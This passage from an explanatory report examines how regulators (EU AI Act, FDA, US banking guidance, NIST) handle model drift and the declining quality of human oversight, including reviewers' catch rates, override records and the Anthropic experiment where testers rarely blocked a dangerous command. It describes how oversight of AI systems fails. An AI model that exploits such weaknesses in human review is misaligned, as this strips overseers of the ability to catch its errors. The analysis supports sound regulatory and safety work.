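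Like the EU's exemption for planned changes, such a plan lets a manufacturer respond to drift quickly, but only in ways it foresaw. It also covers only changes to the device, not to its surroundings. In the breast screening case, the update changed the mammography machines' software, so in the United States the AI manufacturer would have had no change of its own to submit. If it had then adjusted the model's threshold to fix the problem, it might have needed to submit that change, unless its plan covered it.

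Regulators mostly leave monitoring to manufacturers and enforce it through audits and reporting duties. The FDA was still looking for suitable methods in September 2025, when it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. It said the request did not set out new regulatory expectations.

### Grading drift by speed, size, cause and impact

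An organisation still has to decide how urgently to respond to drift. Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging it on four aspects:

| Aspect | Example of lower concern | Example of higher concern |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A change over five to ten years | A change within days or weeks |
| Size | Below a warning threshold set in advance | Above an action threshold set in advance |
| Cause | Slow demographic change | A new clinical guideline |
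| Impact | More routine maintenance | Missed diagnoses |

The direction of the drift also matters, and the review recommends investigating even an unexpected improvement. The size of the drift can be measured in different ways, such as by the fall in accuracy, the rise in calibration error or the number of patients who would receive different treatment. Its impact includes effects on legal compliance, fairness and workload as well as clinical harm.

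The drift in the mammography case was sudden and large, had an identifiable cause, and mainly led to needless follow-up tests. The review suggests immediate measures, such as suspending use, when a diagnostic system drifts suddenly and by a large amount. Closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough for a slow, small drift in a screening system.

Grading impact separately is useful because a model can stay accurate while its consequences change. Suppose a clinic treats every patient with a predicted risk above 20%. As its patients get older, the share above that line rises from 10% to 15%. The predictions may be as accurate as before, but the clinic now treats 50% more people.

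The scheme has no numerical thresholds and no rule for combining the four aspects, so two experts could reasonably grade the same drift differently. It also covers only the data and the model, so a hospital that wanted to grade a decline in doctors' checking would need to add its own measure, such as a catch rate.

Drift can also matter under data protection law. Rotalinti and colleagues note that guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner treats drift as a risk to fairness and accuracy for any AI that processes personal data. The guidance would cover the insurer's model if the insurer operates in the UK.

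### US banking guidance

On 17 April 2026, the three main US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected given changes in products, clients, data or market conditions. This covers data drift and, at least implicitly, concept drift. Banks should also compare model outputs with real outcomes, which reveals performance drift.

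The banking guidance covers drift that occurs when the system itself has not changed better than the AI Act does. If results stay outside the bank's own thresholds, whatever the cause, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. But the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

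The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. It covers a bank's statistical model for credit scoring, but not an AI agent that gathers documents and drafts lending decisions. The Federal Reserve leaves banks to choose suitable controls for such systems. According to the accountancy firm KPMG, the regulators plan to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

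The 2026 guidance says less about human oversight than SR 11-7 did. SR 11-7 told banks to record and analyse cases in which staff overrode a model, because frequent overrides could mean that the model needed revision. The 2026 guidance does not mention overrides. But even SR 11-7 used overrides only to judge the model. A bank whose staff had stopped checking the model's output would have reported few overrides and might have concluded that the model was working well.

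### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and its Playbook suggests ways to follow it. The Playbook entry in *MEASURE-2.4* (myctrl.tools) describes drift as a change in a system's environment so that the assumptions behind its design no longer hold. The entry recommends testing whether inputs and outputs still match those seen before deployment, setting alerts for differences, and checking accuracy as new labels arrive. It also recommends having people review unexpected data and unreliable outputs, and giving them clear responsibilities and training for this.

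Another part of the framework, Manage 4.1, calls for monitoring plans that include ways for people to appeal and override the system's decisions. It sets no target for how many errors those people should catch. The law firm DLA Piper goes further in its advice on the AI Act, recommending that organisations record overrides and use the patterns to improve monitoring and training. Organisations could calculate an intervention rate from these records, but they would still need a seeded-error test to interpret it.

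In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report based on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. The report divides monitoring into six categories, which spoiledlunch's *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Control drift would fit most naturally under human factors. The consultancy iason names drift detection, reliable ground truth and feedback between people and AI among the difficulties in the report. NIST presents these as open questions and does not prescribe a solution.

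### Whether the law requires good oversight

None of these regimes requires an organisation to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch. The AI Act comes closest to setting a standard for the quality of oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

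An organisation could meet these conditions for good oversight while its reviewers miss most errors. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could read and refuse each command, but few blocked the dangerous one. The heart-sound experiment showed that people who know a system can fail can still fail to notice when it does.

The Act has one numerical rule about oversight. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The rule doesn't require measuring how many false matches these people catch. If each independently catches 80%, both will miss only 4%, but if each catches 35%, both will miss 42%. They may also miss the same errors because they see the same image and trust the same system, which would make the rule less effective.

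An authority or a court could read "effectively" as requiring evidence that overseers catch errors. Until one does, job descriptions and training records are an easier way for a deployer to show compliance than test results, but they would not reveal control drift.

### The case for and against numbers in law

A numerical threshold would make the law more predictable. If a provider had to reassess its system whenever the error rate rose by 3 points, it would know when to act. The rule would apply whatever the cause, so it would cover drift that occurs without a change to the system. It would also stop companies from setting their own lenient limits, which the US banking guidance allows. CERRE supports quantitative thresholds for substantial modification where feasible, provided they do not favour particular technologies.

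The main argument against a single threshold is that the same decline can be trivial in one use and dangerous in another. Rotalinti and colleagues observe that more false positives may be acceptable in a screening system, while even a small rise in false negatives can be serious in a system that decides which patients need urgent care. They also expect thresholds to need revision as the consequences of a drift become clearer, but legislators revise laws slowly.

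A fixed threshold would also treat small organisations unfairly. Suppose the normal error rate is 10% and the law requires action above 13%. A company that audits 100 cases a month would exceed the limit by chance in about 12% of months, while one that audits 500 would do so in about 1%. The law would have to specify the sample size and the statistical test as well as the limit.

Organisations may also change their behaviour to improve the number, as companies testing self-driving cars in California may have done. A legal minimum for the catch rate could similarly encourage companies to plant obvious errors.

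CERRE also suggests official lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those in EU guidance for medical software. Such lists are easier to apply than a statistical test, but they can include only changes that somebody makes to a system, so they would not cover drift.

A better compromise would be for the law to require each organisation to set and justify its own thresholds before approval, and to reassess the affected evidence when a threshold is breached. The AI Act already does part of this by requiring providers to state their system's accuracy, but it has no equivalent for oversight. Lawmakers could require the provider to state what share of errors reviewers must catch for its safety argument to hold, and the deployer to test whether its own reviewers achieve it. Someone independent would need to check that the thresholds were not too lenient, but under the present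 rules most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves.
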